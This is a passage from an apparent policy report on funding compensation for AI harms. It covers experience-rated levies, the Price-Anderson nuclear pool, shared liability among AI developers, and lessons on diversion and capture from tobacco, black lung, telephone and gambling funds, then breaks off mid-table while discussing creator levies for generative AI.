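There is less evidence from New Zealand, although it went much further than any US state. Cohen and Dehejia cite a 1989 study by Ian McEwin that found more road deaths under no-fault laws in Australia and New Zealand. That is weak evidence about the rest of New Zealand's scheme, which also covers injuries at home and at work. New Zealand varies its levies on employers by industry and on vehicle owners by type of vehicle, which keeps some financial pressure on dangerous activities. The Auckland briefing still lists whether the incentives for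 safety are "working" as an open question.

The effect could be larger for AI companies. A careless driver risks being hurt in the crash, regardless of the law on damages, but the managers of a voice-cloning company face no such risk when a stranger is defrauded. Bad publicity and regulators may restrain them, but the 6 per cent estimate for drivers doesn't measure how much.

### Making careless companies pay more

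Experience rating restores some of the lost incentive by charging each payer according to the harm its own products have caused. For companies of equal size, a simple version is

levy = *z* × the company's own harm + (1 − *z*) × the average harm per company,

where *z* is between zero and one. If *z* is 0.6, the careless company in the example pays $34 million and the careful one $16 million. The $20 million of safeguards would now save the careless company $24 million, so it would buy them. Any *z* above one-third would be enough.

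A deductible makes a company pay for the first part of the harm it causes. If the deductible were $25 million a year, the careless company would pay $25 million plus half of the $15 million left for the fund, a total of $32.5 million. The safeguards would reduce its payment to $10 million. The deductible has to apply to a year's total harm rather than to each claim, because otherwise the fund would pay nothing towards thousands of small frauds.

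Both methods require the fund to know who caused the harm, but a levy is most useful when nobody knows. Investigating a random sample of claims could help, as it could under an AI Superfund, but it would have the same bias against companies that keep good records.

Rare disasters are harder still, because there may be no past claims to sample. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge them fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. The experts would include the developers, who have a reason to give low estimates. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. However, this method cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

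A fund could also base each company's charge on the precautions it takes. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compulsory pools in finance, health care and employment, with lower contributions for companies that audit their systems for bias and keep people involved in important decisions. Officials can check these practices before any harm occurs, but the discount is only useful if the practices work. Private insurers might also reward precautions. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in ways that make companies safer, while a post from the Institute for Law & AI gives a more hopeful view, provided that policymakers intervene.

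Afroze's pools would pay victims without proof of fault and then recover the money from members whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm. This is especially useful for small losses, because a thousand households that each lost $2,000 are unlikely to sue, but a fund that had paid them all could bring one claim for $2 million. The fund could also afford experts and might notice patterns that no single victim would see. The law creating the fund would have to preserve the fund's right to sue, even if victims gave up theirs.

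The model for these pools is a group of shipowners' clubs, the first of which dates from 1855. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90 per cent of the world's large commercial ships against liability to others. They share claims above $10 million and buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. The clubs show that competitors can pool very large losses. They are weaker support for ending lawsuits, because they insure shipowners who can still be sued.

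### The nuclear pool

US nuclear power has a pool for losses too large for one company. The pool operates under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power by limiting the industry's liability. Congress added the pool itself when it amended the Act in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the current sums. After an accident, the money would come from these sources in turn:

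1. The site's private insurance pays the first $500 million. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share any further damage equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer could provide $15 billion.
3. If that is still not enough, each owner can owe a surcharge of 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor. The total available is then about $16.3 billion.
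4. Congress decides whether to provide more. The Act does not say where the money would come from.

An accident that caused $5.25 billion of damage would use up the $500 million of insurance and leave reactor owners to pay $4.75 billion, or $50 million per reactor. The Act limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the payments would run into a third year, and some victims might have to wait.

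Under the Act, victims can still sue for damages, and after a severe release the reactor's owner has to give up most of its legal defences. In return, the Act caps what the industry can owe. Victims therefore get an easier case and a reliable source of money, but could receive less than their full losses after a very large accident.

No accident has yet required money from the shared layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to payments of about $71 million, all from the first layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for the risk above it.

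The shared layer has the same weakness as a flat levy, because the owner of a well-run reactor owes as much as the owner of a badly run one, even the one that had the accident. But each owner could lose up to $165.9 million per reactor because of another owner's mistake, so it has a reason to care about safety at other plants.

Several people have suggested a similar scheme for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an industry-backed plan in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would provide tens of billions more, and the government would backstop both. CSIS would wait for better data on losses before setting the terms, which seems wise, since a cap set too low would shift much of the risk to the public.

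A pool that collects money only after a disaster would not suit a steady flow of fraud claims. It also relies on its members still being in business when payment is due. That is a safer assumption for nuclear plants, which run for decades, than for AI companies.

### Shared liability among AI companies

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a pool without a fixed cap. If an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. The idea comes from US state schemes in which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

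Suppose a company causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. The other companies owe the remaining $60 billion, in proportion to how risky each one is. If there are three, with risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion.

Friedman mainly hopes that companies would police each other. A developer that slows down for more safety work now risks falling behind its rivals. If it might have to pay for their disasters, it would have a reason to share safety tools with them and to demand outside audits. Competition law could hinder such agreements, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

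One objection is that a company will take more risks if its rivals have to pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company spend everything it has before its rivals owe anything, like an insurance deductible. But bankruptcy could put its models and staff in the hands of a less careful owner. Friedman therefore also considers having the rivals pay sooner, as a loan that the company has to repay.

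The risk scores are a more serious difficulty. Friedman would estimate them from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly reflect how big a company is. A developer that doubled its safety spending would owe just as much as before, unless the formula also counted precautions or expert judgements. Companies might also struggle to monitor rivals that keep their models secret, and developers abroad might never join.

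The proposal depends on the right to sue. Friedman points out that if courts rarely hold AI companies liable, their rivals will have little to fear. Replacing lawsuits with a fund would therefore stop this kind of pool from working, unless the law let the fund or the government claim against the pool.

### When victims have nothing to lose

Some victims would lose nothing if the law barred them from suing, because they could not win anyway. Examples include a worker whose employer lawfully replaced them with software, a publisher whose readers now get their answers from a chatbot, and a household whose power bill rose after a lawful auction. Heavy chatbot users with depression are in a similar position if the product has raised their risk but not doubled it.

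Harms that are too diffuse to litigate can later become grounds for a lawsuit. Illinois gave people a right over their biometric data, which made it possible to sue Clearview AI. Researchers might find that a chatbot more than doubles the risk of depression among teenagers, even if its effect on adults is small. Better record-keeping could identify the tool used to clone a voice. If a legislature bars lawsuits while victims have no workable claims, the bar could block claims that become workable later.

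The greater danger is a bar on lawsuits that covers too much from the start. A legislature might create a fund for psychological harm from chatbots, because most such harm is hard to prove, and bar all lawsuits over it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that particular chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. The bar would also stop cases like theirs. The families may not win, but they know whom to sue, and records of the conversations could help a court decide.

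A bar on suits over unfair algorithms would have a similar effect. Afroze cites SafeRent, a company whose software screens tenants, which settled claims of housing discrimination for $2.3 million. Lawsuits over generative AI are also becoming more common. CSIS cites data from Testudo, a company that sells insurance against such claims, showing that the cumulative number of US suits grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025.

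If a law barred lawsuits over AI in broad terms, a company could try to escape an ordinary claim by pointing to some AI in its product. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a similarly broad exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that a company could lose its cover just because the person suing it mentioned AI.

Some proposals would limit lawsuits without creating a fund. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers that pass a private certification be protected from suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Victims of voice-cloning fraud, for example, could lose the right to sue the developer and receive nothing in exchange. Certification might prevent some of the fraud, but only if the standards were good and the certifiers enforced them. In June 2026, Connecticut chose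 a milder incentive, a law that lets companies use a successful verification as evidence in court but does not stop anyone from suing.

A fund can avoid compensating people twice for the same loss without barring lawsuits. Suppose it pays $30,000 to a family that lost $40,000, and the family later wins the full amount from the company that made the cloning tool. The fund takes back its $30,000 from the award and the family keeps the other $10,000, which brings its total to $40,000. The company pays for the harm a court has traced to it, which reduces the amount the levy has to cover.

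AI companies may still demand a bar on lawsuits in return for accepting a levy, just as they may want creators to give up the right to refuse AI training. Even hopeless lawsuits cost money to defend against, so a bar has some value to the companies. But a company willing to pay much more than those legal costs for a bar probably expects some of the lawsuits to succeed.

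## Keeping the money on its purpose: diversion and capture

Even if a legislature chooses a sensible base, rate and standard of proof, the money may be paying for something else ten years later. This can happen through diversion, which means spending earmarked money on another purpose, or through capture, in which the people who pay into a fund, or receive money from it, control it for their own benefit.

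### Why earmarked money drifts

Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can stand in for any other. Suppose a state spends $50 million a year of its own money on helping fraud victims, and a new levy raises $60 million for the same purpose. In the next budget, the state cuts its own contribution to $10 million and spends the other $40 million on roads. Every levy dollar still goes to fraud victims, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. But total spending on victims has risen by only $20 million, to $70 million, and two-thirds of the levy has in effect paid for roads.

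A legislature can forbid this with a maintenance-of-effort rule, which would require the state to keep spending its own $50 million, adjusted for inflation. The rule works best in the early years, because after a decade nobody knows what the state would have spent without the levy.

Payers also have more reason to lobby than victims do. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose five AI companies of equal size pay a 3 per cent levy on their combined revenue of $30 billion. Cutting the rate to 2 per cent would save each of them $60 million a year, so spending $10 million on lobbyists would be a good investment. The fund would lose $300 million a year, which is less than $1 per US resident. Few people would write a letter to save $1, especially since they would benefit just as much if somebody else wrote it. People who will be defrauded next year have more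 at stake, but they don't yet know that they will be victims.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. On this view, a company might support a levy as long as it could shape the details. Faivre and Cen list some ways to do this, including a narrow base, exemptions, credits and a convenient proxy. They also cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates, although this correlation can't show how much the lobbying achieved.

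The administrator may also resist lowering the rate after the harm has declined. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen argued that officials seek larger budgets, which bring them more staff and standing. An administrator that keeps a percentage of what it collects has an even more direct reason to resist.

### A tobacco settlement with no spending rule

In November 1998, 46 US states settled their lawsuits against the largest cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. The deal was worth $206 billion from four companies, according to Columbia Gorge News. Many people expected the states to spend a good part of the money on preventing smoking, but the agreement didn't require them to.

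US states will collect $21.7 billion from tobacco in the 2026 fiscal year, and their spending on preventing smoking and helping people quit equals 3.4 per cent of that amount, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. The campaign's chart *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* divides the revenue into $7 billion of settlement payments and $14.7 billion of tobacco taxes. The states spend $728.6 million on prevention and quitting, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends $3.3 billion. Texas, which settled separately, spends $6.1 million, or 2.3 per cent of the CDC's recommendation for the state, according to the campaign's page *Texas 1998 State Tobacco Settlement*. In Kentucky, part of a $94.4 million settlement payment supports early childhood and health care funds, but none goes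 specifically to tobacco prevention, according to lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

The 3.4 per cent figure is a little unfair to the states, since nobody promised that all cigarette taxes would go to prevention. Prevention spending is about 10 per cent of the settlement payments alone. The states had also sued to recover medical costs they had already paid, so they had a reasonable claim to use some of the money as they liked.

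The settlement did have some effect. Only three states spent anything on tobacco prevention before 1999, according to the campaign's *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Total spending reached $749.7 million in 2002, fell to $456.7 million in 2012, and has since returned to roughly its 2002 level, though after inflation it is worth little more than half as much. The states broke no rule, because the settlement did not require them to spend the money on prevention.

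### A coal tax that fell behind the disease

Coal miners who breathe dust can develop black lung, an incurable disease. A sick miner's last employer normally has to pay benefits. If that company no longer exists or cannot pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays them. Since 1978 the fund's main source of income has been a tax on each ton of coal. Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo (2023), in *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*, explain that Congress wanted the coal industry, rather than taxpayers in general, to pay for the benefits.

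Before it passed the tax, Congress considered letting the Labor Department adjust the rate to cover the fund's full costs. It instead fixed the rates at 50 cents a ton for coal from underground mines and 25 cents for coal from surface mines, with a cap of 2 per cent of the sale price. These rates soon proved too low. Congress doubled them from 1982 and raised them again in 1986, to $1.10 and 55 cents, with a cap of 4.4 per cent. They have never been higher, although the underground rate would have to exceed $3 to match inflation since 1986. The tax base has also shrunk, because Americans have been buying less domestic coal.

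The higher rates were temporary until 2022, and Congress had to keep renewing them. Connecticut Public (2018) reported the industry's fight against the tax as one expiry date approached. Congress let the higher rates expire, and the underground rate fell to 50 cents for all of 2019. The higher rates lapsed again for nine months in 2022 before Congress made them permanent.

The fund borrows from the Treasury whenever it runs short, which it has done for most of its existence. In 2008 Congress forgave $6.4 billion of its debt and refinanced the rest, expecting the fund to repay it by 2040. Coal tax receipts then fell short of the forecasts. In the 2024 fiscal year, the fund's income covered its benefits, its administration and 31 per cent of its interest and bond repayments, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional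 Budget Justification* puts the share of interest and bond repayments covered in 2025 at 10 per cent. For 2027 it forecasts $115 million in benefits and $291 million in interest, with coal tax receipts covering only 44 per cent of the benefits and none of the interest. The fund will need to borrow about $4.2 billion that year, mostly to repay $3.8 billion of earlier short-term loans.

The National Mining Association (2020), which represents mining companies, says that coal companies have paid more than $22 billion into the fund, more than the claims cost. Even if that is true, the tax could have been too low to prevent the debt, because the money arrived too late. At 5 per cent interest, an unpaid shortfall of $1 billion becomes $2 billion in about 14 years, even if no more miners fall ill.

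Some companies also left the fund with claims they should have paid themselves. The law lets a mine operator insure itself if it provides collateral. Three that did so went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016, and about $865 million of their obligations passed to the fund, according to GAO figures. Their collateral came to $27.4 million, about 3% of that amount.

Congress protected the miners by authorising the fund to spend whatever is necessary on benefits, so its 8,939 beneficiaries continue to receive payments despite the debt. The payers kept their tax low and taxpayers covered the difference, which Congress had created the fund to avoid. Nobody diverted the money to other uses, such as roads or schools.

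### How royalties went round in a circle in Spain

SGAE, Spain's main society for songwriters and composers, collects royalties from broadcasters and a share of the country's copying levy. In June 2017, Spanish police raided its headquarters over a suspected fraud known as "the wheel". The suspected fraud involved broadcasting royalties, but the weakness it exposed could affect any fund that divides a shared pool of money.

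Television stations paid SGAE for the right to broadcast music, and SGAE divided the money among the writers and publishers of the music played. Investigators alleged that some members registered slightly altered versions of old, out-of-copyright works as their own. Stations then broadcast this music late at night, when hardly anyone was watching. Some of the stations owned music publishers that received part of the royalties, so they got back some of what they had paid. Investigators put the suspected fraud at about €100 million between 2006 and 2011.

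The failure was in the rule for dividing the money, which paid too much for airtime when there was almost no audience. The rule was also hard to change from inside, because SGAE gave more votes to members who earned more royalties. Anyone who profited from night-time music therefore gained influence over how the society paid for it. Pressure for reform came largely from outside. A Spanish law limited how much such broadcasts could earn, and the international federation CISAC suspended SGAE for a year in 2019.

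An AI fraud fund would be vulnerable to similar abuse if it accepted weak evidence of loss. Two people could send the same $10,000 back and forth, report each transfer as a scam and claim it from the fund. Checking a random sample of claims would help, and so would looking closely at whoever received the most.

### A telephone charge that keeps rising

The US Universal Service Fund spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for poor households, schools, libraries and rural health care. Telephone companies pay for it with a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, which they can pass on to customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets the percentage every quarter:

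rate = *R* ÷ [0.99 × (*S* − *R*)],

where *R* is the amount the fund needs and *S* is the companies' expected revenue. Subtracting *R* avoids charging companies on the contributions themselves, and the 0.99 allows for bills that nobody pays. For the third quarter of 2026, tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026) gives *S* as $7.22 billion and the bottom of the fraction as $5.17 billion. This implies that the fund needed about $2 billion and that the rate was 38.8 per cent.

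The fund can't build up debts as the Black Lung fund did, because the rate rises whenever revenue falls. If *S* had been a tenth lower, the rate would have been about 45 per cent. The actual rate was 25.2 per cent at the start of 2022, and USAC, the private company that runs the fund, has announced a proposed rate of 48.3 per cent for the first quarter of 2027 (USAC, 2026). At that rate, a customer with $10 of interstate call charges could pay another $4.83. This is the third record in a row (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*).

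Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) points out that the charge still falls on voice calls, although the fund now focuses much more on broadband. Congress defined universal service as something that would change with technology, so this shift isn't diversion, but it is weakening the connection between the people who pay and the people who benefit.

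Consumers' Research, a campaign group, argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress could not let an agency set them without a numerical limit. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The law tells the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for its programmes, and the majority read this as both a minimum and a maximum. It considered the limit meaningful because Congress had also specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it could support. The majority added that a numerical cap might offer no protection, since Congress could set it very high and let the agency choose any amount below it.

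Consumers' Research also objected to the role of USAC, which an association of telephone companies owns. Some of those companies receive subsidies from the fund. The Court accepted the arrangement because USAC only makes recommendations. The FCC appoints USAC's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before they take effect.

That settled the constitutional question, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had broken a different law, which forbids agencies to create corporations without specific permission from Congress. Clement (2026) wrote for the court in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* that Congress had never given that permission for USAC. The court struck down the 38.1 per cent charge for the last quarter of 2025. The ruling directly affects only that charge, but Lide and Stokes (2026) warn in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC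 Lacked Authority to Create USAC* that its reasoning undermines the legal basis of USAC, which has run the fund for almost 30 years. Neenan reports that consumer groups plan to challenge the decision.

The original law could have prevented this dispute with a single clause naming the administrator. The word "sufficient" has held up better, but the FCC can still make a programme more generous and then collect enough to pay for it.

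### Why Britain stopped relying on gambling companies' donations

Britain has charged gambling companies a levy since 6 April 2025. Before that, their licences required them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but they could choose how much to give, and a token sum was enough. Most of the money went to a charity, GambleAware.

The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but for nearly 20 years they preferred donations. When a levy looked likely, larger companies promised to give more. Ministers eventually decided that the contributions were too uneven and that clinics could not plan around income that depended on goodwill. They also worried that patients and researchers didn't trust money from the industry. In 2022 NHS England had stopped taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable about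 where it came from.

The levy is a percentage of gross gambling yield, which is the amount customers stake minus the amount they win back. Most online gambling companies pay 1.1 per cent, betting shops and casinos pay 0.5 per cent, and other businesses pay as little as 0.1 per cent. An online company that takes £100 million in bets and pays out £90 million therefore owes £110,000. The rates are a crude way to charge more for the kinds of gambling that ministers considered riskier.

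The government expected the gambling levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money. Health bodies decide how to spend the treatment share, government departments oversee prevention, and the national research funding agency awards the research grants. Gambling companies have no say in how the money is spent.

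This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government could still use levy money to replace existing spending. NHS England, for example, was already paying for its gambling clinics out of its own budget. The government also has its own stake in gambling, since it collects more than £3 billion a year in gambling taxes, over 30 times what the levy was expected to raise. It is too early to tell whether the new system will help more people than the old one did.

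### Who might want an AI levy?

A large AI company could have good commercial reasons to support a levy. If it faced lawsuits that might cost anything from nothing to $5 billion, it might prefer to pay a fixed $100 million a year to be rid of them. Even a levy that left the right to sue intact could help the company argue, in court or to legislators, that the industry was already paying for the harm.

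A levy can also burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose every company must spend $2 million a year on metering and outside audits. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $20 million. Faivre and Cen warn that lobbying could produce a weak tax that protects established companies and shifts the cost to smaller businesses that use their models.

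The tobacco settlement led states to pass laws that protected the market share of the large cigarette makers they had sued. Those companies raised their prices to pay for the settlement, which would have allowed companies outside it to undercut them. The states therefore required the outside companies to put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow, in case the states sued them later. There was a fair argument for this, because smokers could otherwise have switched to cheaper brands and done themselves the same harm.

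Exempting small AI companies, as Casar's bill does, would reduce the burden, but for some harms the small companies may be the dangerous ones. A voice-cloning service with ten employees and no consent check could do more damage than a large developer. It may be better to charge every company the same percentage of revenue but require detailed audits only of large companies and of products that investigators often find in fraud cases.

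A company's support for a levy doesn't prove bad motives. Some AI companies favour a fund for creators, for example, and may have several reasons. The terms a company asks for are better evidence of its motives, especially if it wants a permanent cap, a bar on lawsuits or seats on the board.

Governments can also become dependent on the revenue. Payments under the tobacco settlement rise and fall with cigarette sales, and several states borrowed against future payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict for smokers. The company said this might bankrupt it, so attorneys general from many of the states that had sued it asked the court to reduce the bond to protect their settlement money.

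A government that relied on an AI levy to balance its budget would face the same temptation when it considered a safety rule that might reduce AI use. The risk is small if the levy raises $900 million for fraud victims and much greater if it raises enough to replace a large part of payroll taxes.

AI revenue is also growing quickly, whereas coal sales and revenue from phone calls have been shrinking. If AI revenue doubled every year, a fixed 3 per cent levy that raised $900 million at first would raise $7.2 billion three years later. Claims might grow much more slowly. A large surplus gives legislators a reason to spend the money on other things, and it may not even help victims. The US vaccine fund has a surplus and still has a queue of claims. A rule like the telephone fund's, which limits collections to what is sufficient, would lower the rate as revenue grew. If claims stayed at $900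 million, a rate of less than 0.4 per cent would cover them after three years, when AI revenue would be $240 billion.

### Can anyone capture a court?

Defenders of levies can reply that every remedy is open to the same abuse. The tobacco money came from lawsuits, and an arbitration panel awarded $8.2 billion in fees to the lawyers for Florida, Mississippi and Texas alone. Stigler's theory was about regulation, so safety rules are no less open to capture than funds are.

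Ordinary litigation has its own biases. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out that a company that is often in court can plan across many cases, settling those it expects to lose before they set a precedent and fighting those it expects to win. A victim who sues once in a lifetime cares only about that case. Companies can also write contracts that send disputes to private arbitration, where customers often cannot bring claims as a group.

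This is a good reply to anyone who compares a real fund with an ideal court. But a fund concentrates the risk, because one decision about its rate or its injury table affects every claim. Courts spread such decisions among many judges, whose budgets don't depend on the defendants. A company would find it harder to influence hundreds of judges than one board.

How much diversion and capture matter depends on what victims could do otherwise. If they had no realistic chance in court, a fund that lost a third of its money to diversion would still pay them more than they would get without the fund. If the law took away claims that some of them could have won, a captured fund could leave them worse off. Keeping the right to sue therefore protects victims against a bad fund. It also helps the public notice one, because courts may accept claims that the fund has rejected.

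### A checklist for an AI levy

Several of these safeguards work against each other. A formula that keeps a fund solvent also makes it easier for a generous administrator to spend more, so it needs to be paired with a precise list of permitted payments. The warning signs are only reasons to investigate, since a rising rate, for example, may just mean there are more victims.

| Safeguard | Experience behind it | Sign that it is failing |
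|---|---|---|
| Write the permitted payments into law | US states could spend tobacco settlement money on anything | Budget documents list levy money under unrelated programmes |
| Require the government to maintain its own spending | Levy money can replace existing funds, as it could at Britain's gambling clinics | Total spending on victims rises by less than the levy raises |
| Set the rate by a formula tied to approved claims, with no expiry date while claims remain | The coal tax was too low and twice lapsed to a lower rate | The fund borrows to pay interest, or holds many years' worth of claims |
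| Review the base every few years | Charges on phone calls now pay largely for broadband | The rate keeps rising although claims do not |
| Demand enough collateral from companies with future obligations | Three coal companies left $865 million of claims and $27.4 million of collateral | Bankrupt companies' claims pass to the fund |
| Keep payers and recipients from controlling the rules | SGAE's highest earners had the most votes | Board members vote on rules that affect their own payments |
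| Check a random sample of claims and all the largest recipients | SGAE paid for music that almost nobody heard | A few claimants receive a growing share of the money |
| Name the administrator in law and base its budget on its workload | A court ruled that the FCC had no authority to create USAC | Overheads grow faster than the number of claims decided |
| Match paperwork to a company's size and risk | Fixed costs weigh most on small companies | Small companies leave the market while large ones lobby to keep the levy |
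| Leave the right to sue in place | A captured fund does most harm when victims have no alternative | Courts uphold the kinds of claim that the fund rejects |

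## A live case: levies to pay creators for generative AI

Of the AI levies meant to compensate for a loss, a payment to writers, musicians and artists is the closest to becoming law. The German government proposed one to the European Commission in November 2026, and the Commission plans to publish copyright legislation in the second quarter of 2027. Mistral, a French AI developer that would have to pay, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. But some record labels and publishers already sell licences to AI companies, and many creators hope to do the same. This levy would therefore compete with a market, unlike a levy for fraud victims, who have little alternative except hopeless lawsuits.

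### Two losses with different victims

The German music collecting society GEMA (2026) told the Bundestag's culture committee that developers had trained generative AI tools on creators' work, mostly without permission or payment, and that the tools' output increasingly competes with human work. Copying for training may infringe copyright, but competition from the output usually doesn't, because copyright protects a particular song or text, not ideas or styles.

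These losses fall on overlapping but different groups of people. A developer may have copied every book by a novelist who retired in 2010, though she has lost no income. A translator who qualified in 2025 may lose half his customers to a model that was not trained on his work. A payment for copying would go to the novelist, and compensation for lost business would go to the translator. Much of the disagreement over how to design a levy comes from trying to make both kinds of payment from one charge.

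The translator has no claim in court, and the novelist's is difficult to prove. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that claimants must show that a developer trained on their work, which they can usually do only if the work is recognisable in the model's output. GEMA won a case of this kind in November 2025, when a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in a form that users could retrieve. But according to Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, when GEMA sued Suno, a music generator, the court applied US law to the training because it had taken place in the United States. A European author's claim over training may therefore depend on American law.

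### Charging for what AI produces

In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), the copyright scholar Senftleben proposed charging AI companies for their systems' output rather than for training. A charge on training would fall mostly on companies that train in Europe and give them a reason to leave, whereas a charge on output would apply to every company that offers its system in Europe. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes Senftleben's claim that charging for output "avoids the risk of disadvantages for EU high-tech industries".

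*Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) likens the payment to the one that European radio stations make for playing commercially released records. An AI company would owe money whenever its system produced something that would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. The company would pay a collecting society, which could pass the money to the societies for music, text and images, and they would pay their members. EU law has rules on copying works for data analysis but none specifically on AI output, so Senftleben thinks a member state could introduce the payment on its own.

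The test would be hard to apply. Copyright can protect modest pieces of writing, such as a tenant's letter to a landlord, so a large share of chatbot replies might pass. Cornelißen raises a similar doubt about the German plan. Advertising copy and pictures clearly compete with human work, but it is unclear whether computer code does. Nobody could examine millions of replies a day, so a collecting society would probably have to sample them, much as societies use surveys to set copying levies. If 40 per cent of a service's output passed the test, a 5 per cent charge on that part would be about 2 per cent of the service's revenue.

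Like Casar's 2 per cent token tax, a levy this small would mainly raise money. If an illustrator charges €300 for a picture and an AI company charges five cents for one, the levy would add a tenth of a cent to the AI picture's price.

Senftleben would keep the ban on output that copies a protected work. The levy would therefore fall mainly on output that takes only ideas and styles, which the law lets people use for free, so it needs a separate justification. One is the "paying public domain", an old proposal that people who profit from works no longer in copyright should pay to support living artists. Applied to AI, it would entitle today's creators as a group to payment for styles that a model has learned from all of human culture. A legislature could instead give creators a right to payment whenever a prompt activates patterns the model learned from their works. Senftleben also finds a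 basis for the levy in international copyright law, which forbids exceptions that unreasonably harm creators but allows payment to reduce the harm to an acceptable level.

A weakness of the public domain argument is that human painters also earn a living from styles they did not invent, and nobody charges them for it. The best reply is that one model can fill a market that a single imitator would barely affect. This difference in scale is a reason to worry about displaced artists, but it does little to identify which artists a model has borrowed from.

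### Payment without proof of copying

Drexl (2025), a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, draws that conclusion in *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*. Drexl distinguishes competing by imitating a work from competing by making a different one. Copyright stops the first, which encourages the second. Generative AI also makes different works, so copyright permits it, even though it may drive human creators out of the market.

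Drexl would therefore give authors a right to a share of AI revenue, whether or not anyone used their work. Companies that commercially provide or operate AI systems would owe it because they make AI output possible in the country. In return, developers could use works for training without permission, at least as long as the output did not reproduce those works. Drexl would pay only authors, not publishers or other copyright businesses, partly because those businesses are themselves replacing creators with AI.

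Collecting societies would pay the money as a surcharge on what they had paid each author over the previous five years, according to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*. This avoids having to trace copying, and using a five-year period partly protects authors whose income has collapsed. Suppose a society paid an illustrator €1,000 a year for two years and then, as AI took over her market, €200 a year for three. A 10 per cent surcharge on her five-year average of €520 would give her €52, compared with €20 if it were based on the latest year alone.

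The formula still depends more on past success than on present loss. The translator who qualified in 2025 would get almost nothing, and so would anyone in a field where collecting societies bring in little money. Drexl suggests spending part of the revenue on training for authors, which could help newcomers. Either method would require changing the law, because collecting societies must currently distribute money according to the use of works.

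For journalism, Drexl would add a levy on households, modelled on Germany's broadcasting fee. Voters would decide each year which press publishers received the money. A publisher would qualify only if it met quality standards and spent a minimum share of its costs on paying journalists, which would discourage it from replacing reporters with AI. AI companies would not pay this levy, so it would be a subsidy for a public good rather than compensation from the industry that caused the loss.

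### What the new designs ask creators to give up

In a speech on 9 November 2026 outlining the German plan, Hubig said the payment should depend on where AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". On 27 November the news agency dpa reported on the government's submission to the Commission, which was still unpublished the next day. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, writes that the proposal would also make companies prove that their models comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained them.

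Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, made a proposal between the speech and the dpa report. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) would have companies pay a percentage of their EU revenue from access to AI models into a single European fund. It develops an idea from Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025).

| Design | What triggers the payment | Base | Who gets the money | What creators give up |
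|---|---|---|---|---|
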